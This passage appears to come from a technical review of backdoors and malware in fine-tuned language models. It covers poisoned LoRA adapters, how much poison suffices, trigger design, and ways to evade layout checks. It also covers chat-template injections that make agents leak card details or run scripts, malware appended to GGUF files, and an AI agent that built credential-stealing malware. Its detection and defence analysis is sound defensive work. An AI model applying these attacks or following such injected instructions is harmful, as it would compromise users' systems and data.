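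Attackers who know about FedGraph could also try to make their updates less alike. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested earlier defences with attacks adapted to them, and broke most of them using only one or two malicious nodes out of 20.

FedGraph has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. One compromise would be to compare them inside a TEE on the server, so that the operator sees only the average. The nodes would then have to trust the TEE's manufacturer.

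A backdoor can also enter through honest nodes that unknowingly collect poisoned data. Drones that gather data in the same area could all pick up the same planted examples. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, spread such examples across ten honest nodes that were training adapters for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 93% to almost 100%, and with 2% poisoned, it was still over 70%. One trigger was the word "Firstly". FreqFed and an older defence, Krum, worked while fewer than half of the nodes had poisoned data but failed once most nodes had it.

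Filtering the data on the nodes may be better in this situation. In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each node groups its training examples by the gradients they produce and sends the server only the average of its largest group. The server combines these averages into a common reference point, and each node keeps the examples that group with it. In tests with 25 nodes and 10% poisoned data, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and cut the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, with similar accuracy on ordinary questions.

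This filter does not require the server to inspect the adapters, so it could work alongside secure aggregation. But it depends on the nodes to remove the poison, and a malicious drone can skip that step.

### Differential privacy over a wireless link

Differential privacy, which Ran and colleagues tested on Llama-2 adapters, protects single records even in an update that others can read. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S,

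P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 3, adding or removing a record can make an outcome up to about 20 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

Nodes usually limit the size of their gradients and add the noise themselves. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Differential Privacy over Wireless Networks*, use the noise of the radio channel instead. Each device shrinks any gradient that is longer than a limit C and transmits the values directly as signal strengths, without the error correction that would normally remove noise. For T training rounds, ε is proportional to

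a · h · C · √(T ln(1/δ)) / √N₀

where a is the amplification at the sender, h is the strength of the channel and N₀ is the noise power. A device with a good channel has to transmit more weakly to keep the same ε.

Training both LoRA matrices, A and B, makes the noise worse because their errors multiply. Kang and colleagues fix A and train only B. They choose an A with perpendicular rows of equal length so that it doesn't amplify noise more in some directions than in others.

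In a simulation, 15 devices trained an image model on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image. At ε = 3, fixing matrix A and training only the other matrix reached about 85% accuracy, while training both stayed close to random guessing. Similar models usually exceed 95% without noise, so the privacy protection probably lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Training both matrices still failed at ε = 10 and worked only at ε = 100, which offers practically no privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) points out that fixing A also restricts what the adapter can learn.

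The main weakness is that the privacy guarantee is meant to hold against an untrusted server but relies partly on noise in that server's own receiver. If the receiver were quieter than the devices assume, the server would get a clearer gradient and ε would be larger. The secrecy rate similarly depends on assumptions about an eavesdropper's equipment. A device can avoid this problem by adding its own noise before transmission.

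Kang and colleagues' system also leaves the devices' encoded inputs unprotected. The devices send these inputs, along with gradients, to the server, which holds the adapter and most of the model. The system protects the gradients, mainly to hide labels such as a diagnosis.

Noise can also suppress backdoors, but it can badly degrade the model's output. In Chen and colleagues' tests, standard differential privacy at ε = 3 reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model produced gibberish. FLAME's milder noise left the rate between 47% and 87%.

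### Proving that a node trained as it said

A node could instead prove that its update came from the agreed training procedure. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or weights used in it.

The node first publishes commitments, which fix the values it will use but keep them hidden. It then proves that it correctly ran the model, computed the gradients and updated the adapter in a training step. For matrix multiplications, the proof encodes the matrices as polynomials and reduces the calculation to a check at a random point, where a wrong result would almost certainly fail. Functions such as softmax do not fit this method, so the node proves that their inputs and outputs appear in a precomputed table.

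Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For one training step on one example:

| | Smallest model (3B) | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Making the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Making the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

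VeriLoRA takes far more time, though it does not reduce accuracy by adding noise. At VeriLoRA's speeds, proving one pass through 1,000 examples would take over three days for the smallest model if the node proved each example separately. A drone could perhaps check such a proof but could not realistically produce one.

The proof would stop a node from inventing an update or enlarging it after training, as the attackers in Chen and colleagues' experiments did. A node could still train correctly on poisoned examples, because the commitment shows only that the node used a particular dataset, not that the dataset is harmless.

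## Backdoored adapters published for others to download

Someone who publishes an adapter on a model hub controls the whole training process, whereas a malicious node in federated training has to contend with other nodes' updates, which dilute its poisoned ones. Hashes and signatures can't expose a backdoor that the publisher put there. Scans for malicious code also miss it, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

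People are also more willing to try a stranger's adapter than a stranger's full model. Well-known companies already offer good base models, but an adapter for a particular subject or fictional character often comes from an individual, and it takes little effort to download and test. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,909 adapters on Hugging Face for one version of Llama-2-7B, 96% of them LoRA adapters. Many people run these adapters on their own computers, where no company monitors the output.

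### Poisoning a useful adapter

In an earlier version of that study, from 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether one adapter could be both useful and harmful. They trained two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for programming on about 20,000 examples and one for maths on about 800. They then trained each adapter a little further on a poisoned set only 1% to 2% the size of its original training set, or roughly 8 to 16 examples for the maths adapter.

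One backdoor inserted an unrelated company's name into answers about a specific company. The second made the model give negative answers about a politician whenever a question mentioned that politician. GPT-3.5 rated how positive those answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Adapter | Task score | Answers with the unwanted name | Positivity about the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, clean | 19.8% | 0% | 73 |
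| Programming, name backdoor | 19.4% | 85% | – |
| Programming, politician backdoor | 22.0% | – | 30 |
| Maths, clean | 30.2% | 0% | 76 |
| Maths, name backdoor | 29.9% | 92.5% | – |
| Maths, politician backdoor | 29.3% | – | 32 |

Without any adapter, Llama-2-7B scored 17.4% in programming and 27.7% in maths. A user who tried a poisoned adapter on its advertised task would therefore see the expected improvement. The differences between the clean and poisoned adapters' scores are small and go in both directions, so they are probably noise.

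The name backdoor also survived when a user loaded the poisoned maths adapter with a clean programming adapter. The unwanted name appeared in 80% of the relevant answers. When the programming adapter was poisoned instead, the name appeared in 55%.

The effect partly carried over to a different base model, Llama-2-chat, which its developers had trained to avoid harmful output. The maths adapter still improved that model's maths and inserted the name 60% of the time. The programming adapter made Llama-2-chat slightly worse at programming and inserted the name only 15% of the time. A backdoor seems to transfer to another base model about as well as the rest of the adapter does.

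### Adding one backdoor to many adapters

Poisoning adapters through further training takes a separate run for each one. Liu and colleagues therefore tried training a backdoor adapter once and combining it with an existing adapter. They call this merging, although the result is still a separate adapter and the base model is unchanged.

There are two simple ways to combine adapters. Adding their thin matrices gives

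(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. They come from the same mismatch that causes an error when a federated server averages B and A separately. Placing the matrices next to each other avoids them:

[B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where the semicolon means that A₁ sits on top of A₂. The combined adapter's rank is the sum of the two ranks, so the file is larger, but it represents both changes exactly.

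The 2024 experiments combined adapters by simple addition. Adding the name backdoor to the maths adapter left the maths score at 29.9%, and the unwanted name appeared in 90% of the relevant answers. The politician backdoor became much weaker when added this way, with a positivity score of 51, compared with 32 after further training.

For the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues used the exact method and a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, reply with hostility, or refuse ordinary requests. Each cell below gives the score on the adapter's proper task, followed by the attack success rate:

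| How the adapter was made | Common sense | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean adapter | 87.5% / – | 65.0% / – | 43.7% / – |
| One training run on task data and poison | 87.4% / 99.7% | 64.9% / 99.6% | 16.9% / 100% |
| Clean adapter, then trained on poison | 41.3% / 99.8% | 23.6% / 99.7% | 10.6% / 99.9% |
| Combined with a backdoor in the same layers | 85.9% / 55.3% | 60.2% / 84.8% | 18.6% / 96.4% |
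| Combined with a backdoor in the feed-forward layers | 84.8% / 95.8% | 62.7% / 98.0% | 34.9% / 99.6% |

The last method kept most of the adapter's usefulness on common-sense and medical questions and needed no new training for each task. It still lowered the programming adapter's score by about a fifth, which a careful user might notice. With another base model, Mistral-7B, it lowered the programming score from 34.3% to 19.7%, and the backdoor worked 83% of the time on common-sense adapters. The threat is real, but the attack is easier to notice on some tasks and models than on others. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they warn against assuming that the results extend to other kinds of backdoor.

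Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2026 survey after re-running published attacks under uniform conditions. The attacks' success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. One attack, which trains a backdoor in one language and activates it in another, was originally reported to work almost perfectly on larger models. It failed completely on the models with one to four billion weights that Li and colleagues tested. They also found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples could weaken a model's safety training, so an adapter can be unsafe even if its publisher meant no harm.

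The method also works on image generators. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes MasqLoRA, an attack on their adapters that produced a picture of the attacker's choice on 99.8% of attempts.

### Where the backdoor sits

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A LoRA adapter can change the matrices in either kind of layer or both.

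Liu and colleagues removed one part at a time from the poisoned maths adapter to find out which part held the backdoor. Removing the feed-forward part reduced the share of relevant answers containing the unwanted name from 92.5% to 35%, while the maths score stayed at about 30%. Removing any one of the four attention parts left the rate between 75% and 95%.

The politician backdoor was less concentrated in the feed-forward part. Removing that part raised positivity from 32 to 69, but removing one of the attention parts raised it almost as much, to 63. The 2025 version has a clearer result for the backdoor that produced hostile replies. Its success rate fell from 100% to zero when Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward part and stayed at 100% when they removed any other part.

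Lelle (2026) found further evidence with a different method in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle ran the same triggered inputs through clean and poisoned versions of a small model, and replaced some of the poisoned version's internal values with the clean ones, four layers at a time. Replacing the output of the feed-forward layers reduced attack success from 73% to 3% at the most effective position. Replacing the values that attention layers pass between words never reduced it below 47%. The experiment compared only one pair of adapters on 30 inputs, but it tests cause and effect more directly than measuring which weights changed most.

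Deleting the feed-forward part of every downloaded adapter would still be a poor defence. The backdoor concentrates there when the adapter has a feed-forward part, but attention matrices alone can also carry it. In the 2025 experiments, adapters that changed only attention matrices reached 100% attack success when trained on poisoned data.

A hub could instead look for unusual combinations of layers. Adding a feed-forward backdoor to an adapter that changes only two kinds of attention matrix gives it a layout that hardly any honest publishers use. Liu and colleagues evaded this check by filling in the missing parts, which gave the adapter one of the most common layouts. The average attack success rate and common-sense score stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the earlier results.

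### How little poison is enough

Lelle studied an adapter that people might install as a security measure. It classifies prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (text written to override a model's instructions). The backdoor made it classify injections as harmless if they began with the trigger, so an attacker who knew the trigger could get injections past the adapter.

The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. The test set had 116 prompts, including 60 injections.

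| Poisoned examples | As a share of the clean set | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 94.5% |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 9.2% | 100% | 94.8% |

The rows for 15, 19 and 23 examples are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs. Lelle gives 25 examples as 4.2% of the training set, but that percentage fits 23 examples. The error makes little practical difference, as the correct figure is 4.6% of the clean set, or 4.4% if the total includes the poisoned examples.

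Ordinary testing would not have exposed this backdoor. The adapter with 25 poisoned examples in its training data had the same accuracy as the clean adapter from the same series, and both caught 91.7% of the injections that did not contain the trigger.

The attack needed even fewer poisoned examples on a larger model. On the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, seven gave an average success rate of 66%, and 15 gave 96%. The attack was less reliable with a smaller adapter. On the small model, 25 examples gave a success rate of only 53% at rank 8, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. However, users can't rely on a low rank as a defence, because the publisher chooses it.

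### Why not knowing the trigger matters

A defender cannot test every trigger an attacker might have chosen. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different sequences of just five. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and argues that a practical detector should therefore assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

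A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which gives defenders some help. Lelle's main trigger cited one numbered document from a series of Internet standards. After training on 50 poisoned examples, the small Qwen model also responded to citations of other documents in that series 96% of the time, but to similar citations of other organisations' standards only 17% of the time. The model had learned to react to the name of the series, not to technical citations in general, so a defender who tested many citations but left out this series could easily miss the backdoor.

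A different base model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, learned from the same poisoned data to react mainly to the common short word at the start of the trigger. In the two runs where the attack worked well, 84% to 90% of injections got through when they followed a phrase that began with the same letters, even if the phrase was otherwise meaningless. A defender therefore can't work out from the trigger alone which inputs will activate a backdoor.

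Lelle also tried a longer trigger made mostly of common English words. The small Qwen model learned it less reliably, with an average success rate of 79% over three runs. The backdoor responded to slight rewordings of the trigger but to almost nothing else, so it was the hardest of the three cases to find by guessing.

### Detecting a backdoor from behaviour

Lelle's behavioural detector places many different phrases in front of known injections and measures how often each phrase makes the adapter call them harmless. If rᵢ is that rate for phrase i, and there are m phrases, the detector calculates

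mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

gap = (largest r) − mean.

A large gap means that one phrase has an unusual effect, which is typical of a weak or narrow backdoor. A high mean suggests a backdoor that responds to many related phrases. These are some of the results with 21 phrases, including the trigger:

| Poisoned examples | Largest rate | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
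| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Lelle then tested the detector on 34 adapters for the small Qwen model. Four were clean, and 30 were trained on data with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The measure was again AUC, here the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Phrases tested | AUC of the gap | AUC of the mean | Poisoned adapters caught with no false alarms |
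|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
| 20, without the trigger but with related citations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
| 15, with nothing from the same series | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 with the gap, 26 with the mean |

The defender did not need the exact trigger as long as the list included a similar phrase. When the list had no related phrase, the detector missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable. That result was partly luck, because the stronger backdoors also responded weakly to other technical citations.

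The earlier result was lucky and did not hold for the longer trigger. When Lelle removed that trigger and its close variants from the list, the three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The mean did slightly better, flagging two of the three poisoned adapters.

The small number of clean adapters is a serious weakness. An AUC of 1.000 on this group means that the detector correctly ordered all 120 pairs of a clean and a poisoned adapter, but those pairs include only four different clean adapters. The same four set the alarm threshold at a gap of 0.025. In the experiment with the longer trigger, one clean adapter for the same base model had a gap of 0.031 on the full list of phrases, so this threshold would have produced a false alarm. That list had 45 phrases instead of 21, and a longer list makes a high rate more likely to occur by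 chance.

The limit worked better on other base models, though these tests were also small. It correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters for the seven-billion-weight Qwen model, and one clean and three poisoned adapters for Llama.

The detector also has an easier task here than in many others, because the defender of a security filter knows that an attacker wants harmful prompts labeled harmless. Someone checking a general chatbot adapter would not know whether to look for insults, product placement or faulty code.

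### Detecting a backdoor from weights

Lelle's second detector doesn't run the model, so it needs no list of phrases. It uses the change BA that the adapter makes to each of 196 matrices in the base model. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, it calculates

s = ‖BA‖ / √(dk),

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result s is the typical size of an entry. For a change with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), the squared entries add up to 125, and s = √(125/4), or about 5.6. The detector's score for the whole adapter is the standard deviation of the 196 values of s, which measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes across the model.

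A general-purpose version of the score would have to include the constant α/r from the configuration file, which was 1 in Lelle's main experiments.

On the same 34 adapters, the clean ones scored from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴, so the AUC was 1.000. The weight detector caught all six adapters that one or both behavioural scores had missed without related phrases. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

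However, the lowest score among the poisoned adapters was only about 1% above the highest among the clean ones. This gap was about a third as wide as the range of the clean scores.

With the seven-billion-weight model, the scores of clean and poisoned adapters overlapped. Lelle compared four clean adapters, which scored from 5.78 to 6.32, with 19 poisoned ones, which scored from 5.73 to 6.42, in units of 10⁻⁵. The AUC fell to 0.65, which means that the detector correctly ordered 49 of the 76 pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. The random numbers used to start each training run affected the score more than the poison did. Lelle tried 19 statistics of this kind, and the best reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

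The original statistic also failed on Llama, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others separated the adapters perfectly. That separation is weak evidence because there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A random score would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20, and Lelle compared at least ten scores.

The right limit also depends on the adapter's rank. The limit that worked at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. A defender can read the rank from the configuration file and set a separate limit for each rank, but this requires a set of clean adapters for every combination of base model and rank.

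Even that may not be enough on a public hub. Lelle's adapters for a given base model all learned the same task from the same clean data, with the same training settings apart from rank. Honest publishers use different datasets, training lengths and learning rates, which could easily change a score by more than 1%. Rane's weight-based classifier had a similar problem, labelling adapters of an unfamiliar rank as medical. Lelle also did not test whether an attacker who knew the statistic could train an adapter that scores normally.

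For now, the behavioural detector looks more useful if the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The weight detector seems better suited to a company that checks many adapters made with the same recipe and has plenty of clean ones for comparison.

### Other ways to find or remove a backdoor

A defender can also search for a trigger instead of relying on a fixed list. Lelle adapted an older method, Neural Cleanse, to try many short phrases and gradually alter the most promising ones to push the model towards the harmless label. It separated all three poisoned adapters from the three clean ones. This addresses the defender's main disadvantage more directly than a fixed list does, but six adapters are too few to show how reliable the search is, and the defender still has to know which wrong answer to look for.

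CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products and is describing its own method. Using two stages is reasonable in principle, since Lelle's weight detector caught what the behavioural detector missed on the small model, but adding it on the seven-billion-weight model would have brought almost no benefit. Independent researchers would need to test CrowdStrike's method on base models and triggers that its developers had not seen, with far more than four clean adapters.

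Any detector that looks for hidden triggers may also flag harmless ones, since some owners plant a secret trigger in an adapter as a watermark.

Removing a backdoor is similarly difficult without the trigger, and knowing the trigger does not guarantee success. In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues trained a defensive adapter on harmless answers to questions that contained the trigger, then combined it with the poisoned maths adapter. This reduced the share of relevant answers containing the unwanted name from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the defensive training data reduced it further but did not eliminate the backdoor.

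In 2025, Liu and colleagues tried a general safety adapter that required no such knowledge. It reduced the average attack success rate from 99.6% to 90.6% for medical adapters and to 98.5% for programming adapters. Its designers built it to reduce openly harmful output, such as abuse, rather than to counter backdoors.

In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 complete models with up to eight billion weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal values while it runs. A direction calculated from general questions worked no better than a random one, while one calculated from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not have the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a repaired model may seem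 less damaged than it is.

Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Users therefore can't assume that strong safety training in the base model will neutralise a poisoned adapter.

Training an adapter in-house is sometimes safer than downloading one. Lelle's filter needed only 546 examples and 200 training steps, so a company could probably make a similar one more easily than it could prove that a stranger's was clean. But an attacker may have poisoned the training data too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned models, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Still, 546 short examples are easier to check than an adapter's weights, because people can read the examples before training on them.

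## Malware hidden in fine-tuned model files on Hugging Face

The backdoors that Liu et al. and Lelle studied consist of learned weights, but a downloaded model can contain more than weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. A repository is a folder that holds a model's files and their earlier versions. The scan found five malicious repositories, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November 2026.

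All five contained complete models, advertised as well-known models altered to refuse fewer requests. Someone who merges an adapter into its base model can distribute the result the same way.

### GGUF files and chat templates

The five models used GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. A GGUF file starts with a header, metadata and a table of tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), followed by the tensors. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that large developers usually release full-precision weights, which volunteers convert into smaller GGUF files. Users are therefore accustomed to getting these files from strangers.

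The metadata usually include a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into input text for the model. For a single question, the template writes a marker to open the user's turn, then the question, then markers to close that turn and open the model's turn. Templates also have to handle tools and different reasoning modes, so the language they are written in allows conditions and loops. A template can therefore insert any text into the prompt, and the user doesn't see it in the chat window.

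### The two parts of the largest campaign

An account called Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last tensor. The tensor table determines where the model data end:

end of model data = start of data section + end of farthest tensor.

Suppose the data section starts 10 MB into the file and the farthest tensor ends 4,500 MB after that. The model data then end at 4,510 MB, so a 4,521.47 MB file has 11.47 MB left over. Programs such as llama.cpp load only what the table lists and ignore the rest without a warning.

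The hidden program needed a user to start it. On 26 November, the account replaced both chat templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a one-line command. If a user copied that command into a Windows command line, the command extracted the program from the model file and ran it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) lists the program's abilities, including reading saved browser passwords, recording keystrokes and watching through the webcam. The program also mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

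A second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model with no program inside. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

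### Why a quality check finds nothing

A model's benchmark score depends on its weights and the prompts it receives, so storing a program after the weights in the model file does not change the score. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not reveal the program either, nor would a weight statistic such as Lelle's.

A poisoned template changes some answers, but testers can easily miss it. Mir2k's templates were harmless until 26 November, so even someone who read every answer before then would have found nothing wrong. After that date, the strange command appeared openly above an ordinary answer. A benchmark that supplies its own prompt format bypasses the template in the file, so it would still not have revealed the command.

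Fogel and colleagues had already measured how well a template can hide an attack. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, and p is the attacker's instruction, the altered template T′ gives

- T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so an ordinary quality check cannot detect the change.

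They tested 18 models with 500 factual questions under each condition. The hidden instruction asked for answers that were wrong but plausible. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
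| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Larger models in the same family were usually more vulnerable, probably because they follow instructions better, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Three of the models gave similar results when run in four programs, so switching programs is no defence.

The attack also worked on agents. In four trials, a web-browsing agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server every time it reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a larger set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

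Existing defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they guard against instructions in users' messages or in outside material such as web pages, while the template adds its instruction at the system level, where the operator's instructions normally go. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

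### How to read the scan's numbers

The headline of Düzgün's report counts the downloads as "2400+ Victims", although Düzgün acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. KIberblick criticises the headline and points out that the number of infected computers is unknown. It could be far below the 2,428 downloads. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and they could infect only users who ran the command on Windows. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that activated it.

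The download count isn't a firm upper limit on the number of people affected either, because one download to a company's server can supply many employees. The count had also risen to 2,807 by 28 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Hugging Face then disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available on 29 November from Ollama's library, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by matching its hash to that of a known malicious file.

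The number of malicious repositories is a minimum, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and leftover bytes and could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The scan also covered only a single point in time. Mir2k changed its templates on the day of the scan, so a search for poisoned templates one day earlier would have passed both models.

Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the five malicious ones make up about one in 45,000. However, users don't pick repositories at random, and the attackers advertised "uncensored" models, a much smaller group. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. If the number was similar in November, the malicious share of that group was closer to one in 1,300.

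### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors is a format for model weights designed to replace pickle, PyTorch's older default. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, while a safetensors file contains only tensors and a description of them.

The safetensors loader also refuses a file if the listed tensors do not fill its data section exactly. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an early version would still load a file after an attacker appended any data to it. The format's rules, documented on Docs.rs, now forbid gaps in the data. Mir2k's method of hiding a program would therefore fail with safetensors.

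| | GGUF | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data after the weights | Loaders ignore it | The loader refuses the file |
| Chat template | Usually in the same file | In a separate file |
| Backdoor in the weights | Possible | Possible |

Safetensors does not make the template safe, because the template is in a separate file that an attacker can poison. A repository with safetensors weights can also include Python code, which some models need in order to load.

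### Attacks through custom code

On 24 November, the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama model on Hugging Face that contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user allowed custom code. Two pickle files contained the same code in case the user loaded those instead.

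Testing this model would have exposed it immediately, since it could not produce any answers. By then, however, the code would already have collected passwords and keys from the machine. Loading the Mir2k model files did nothing harmful, and the attack required the user to run a command.

An AI agent built the fake model and, 14 seconds after the upload, tested it on its own machine. The test published the agent's own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model with no weights files, and Hugging Face displayed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

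Users can normally avoid this attack by refusing custom code. Hugging Face's libraries refuse it by default, through a setting called trust_remote_code. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found ways around that setting in Diffusers, a library for image, video and audio models with about seven million downloads a month.

Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step. If the check missed something that the loader treated as custom code, it would run without permission. In one version of the attack, a file with a particular name was enough to cause this. The returned model still worked, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

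Another version exploited the delay between two requests. Diffusers downloaded and checked the configuration before requesting the rest of the repository, so a malicious owner could add custom code in between. The delay was only about 0.3 seconds, but the owner of a popular model could repeatedly add and remove the code so that a small share of new downloads included it.

These flaws could let custom code run even after a user had refused it. Zaban and Shani reported them on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face fixed them in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 30 April. Two of the three official entries for the flaws list a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and the entry for the timing flaw lists 7.5. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) distinguishes them from the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which went through dataset processing. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the attacks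 themselves and do not report any by criminals.

### Defences

| Defence | Program after the weights | Poisoned template | Custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Blocks it | No protection | No protection |
| Refusing custom code | No protection | No protection | Blocks it, unless the check has a flaw |
| Rebuilding the file | Removes it | Works if the template is replaced | No protection |
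| Fixing the revision | Blocks later additions | Blocks later changes | Blocks later changes |

None of these would remove a backdoor that was already in the weights.

Scanning is harder to place in the table because scanners look for different things. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a virus scan of every file after each change, but KIberblick reports that the documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB. A nine-billion-weight model such as Mir2k's first one takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. Other scanners on the site look mainly for dangerous code in formats such as pickle.

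Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the site's completed scans raised no warning. They had reported the problem in June 2025, but Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

A scanner could look for templates that check the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. Fogel and colleagues think this would have caught their own examples, but an attacker can disguise the code. Comparing a template with the original developer's version is more thorough, though it also flags harmless customisations. In April 2026, the researchers counted only 3,130 different templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so Hugging Face could probably have someone review each new template once instead of relying entirely on automatic rules.

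Users can also ignore the template in the file and supply one they have reviewed. They should inspect the downloaded file rather than the website. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned that an attacker can make a repository page show a clean template while the download contains a different one.

Rebuilding copies the listed tensors into a new file and leaves out everything after them. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that does this without changing the weights. KIberblick had not tested it and advises running it in isolation. A rebuilt file no longer matches the publisher's hash.

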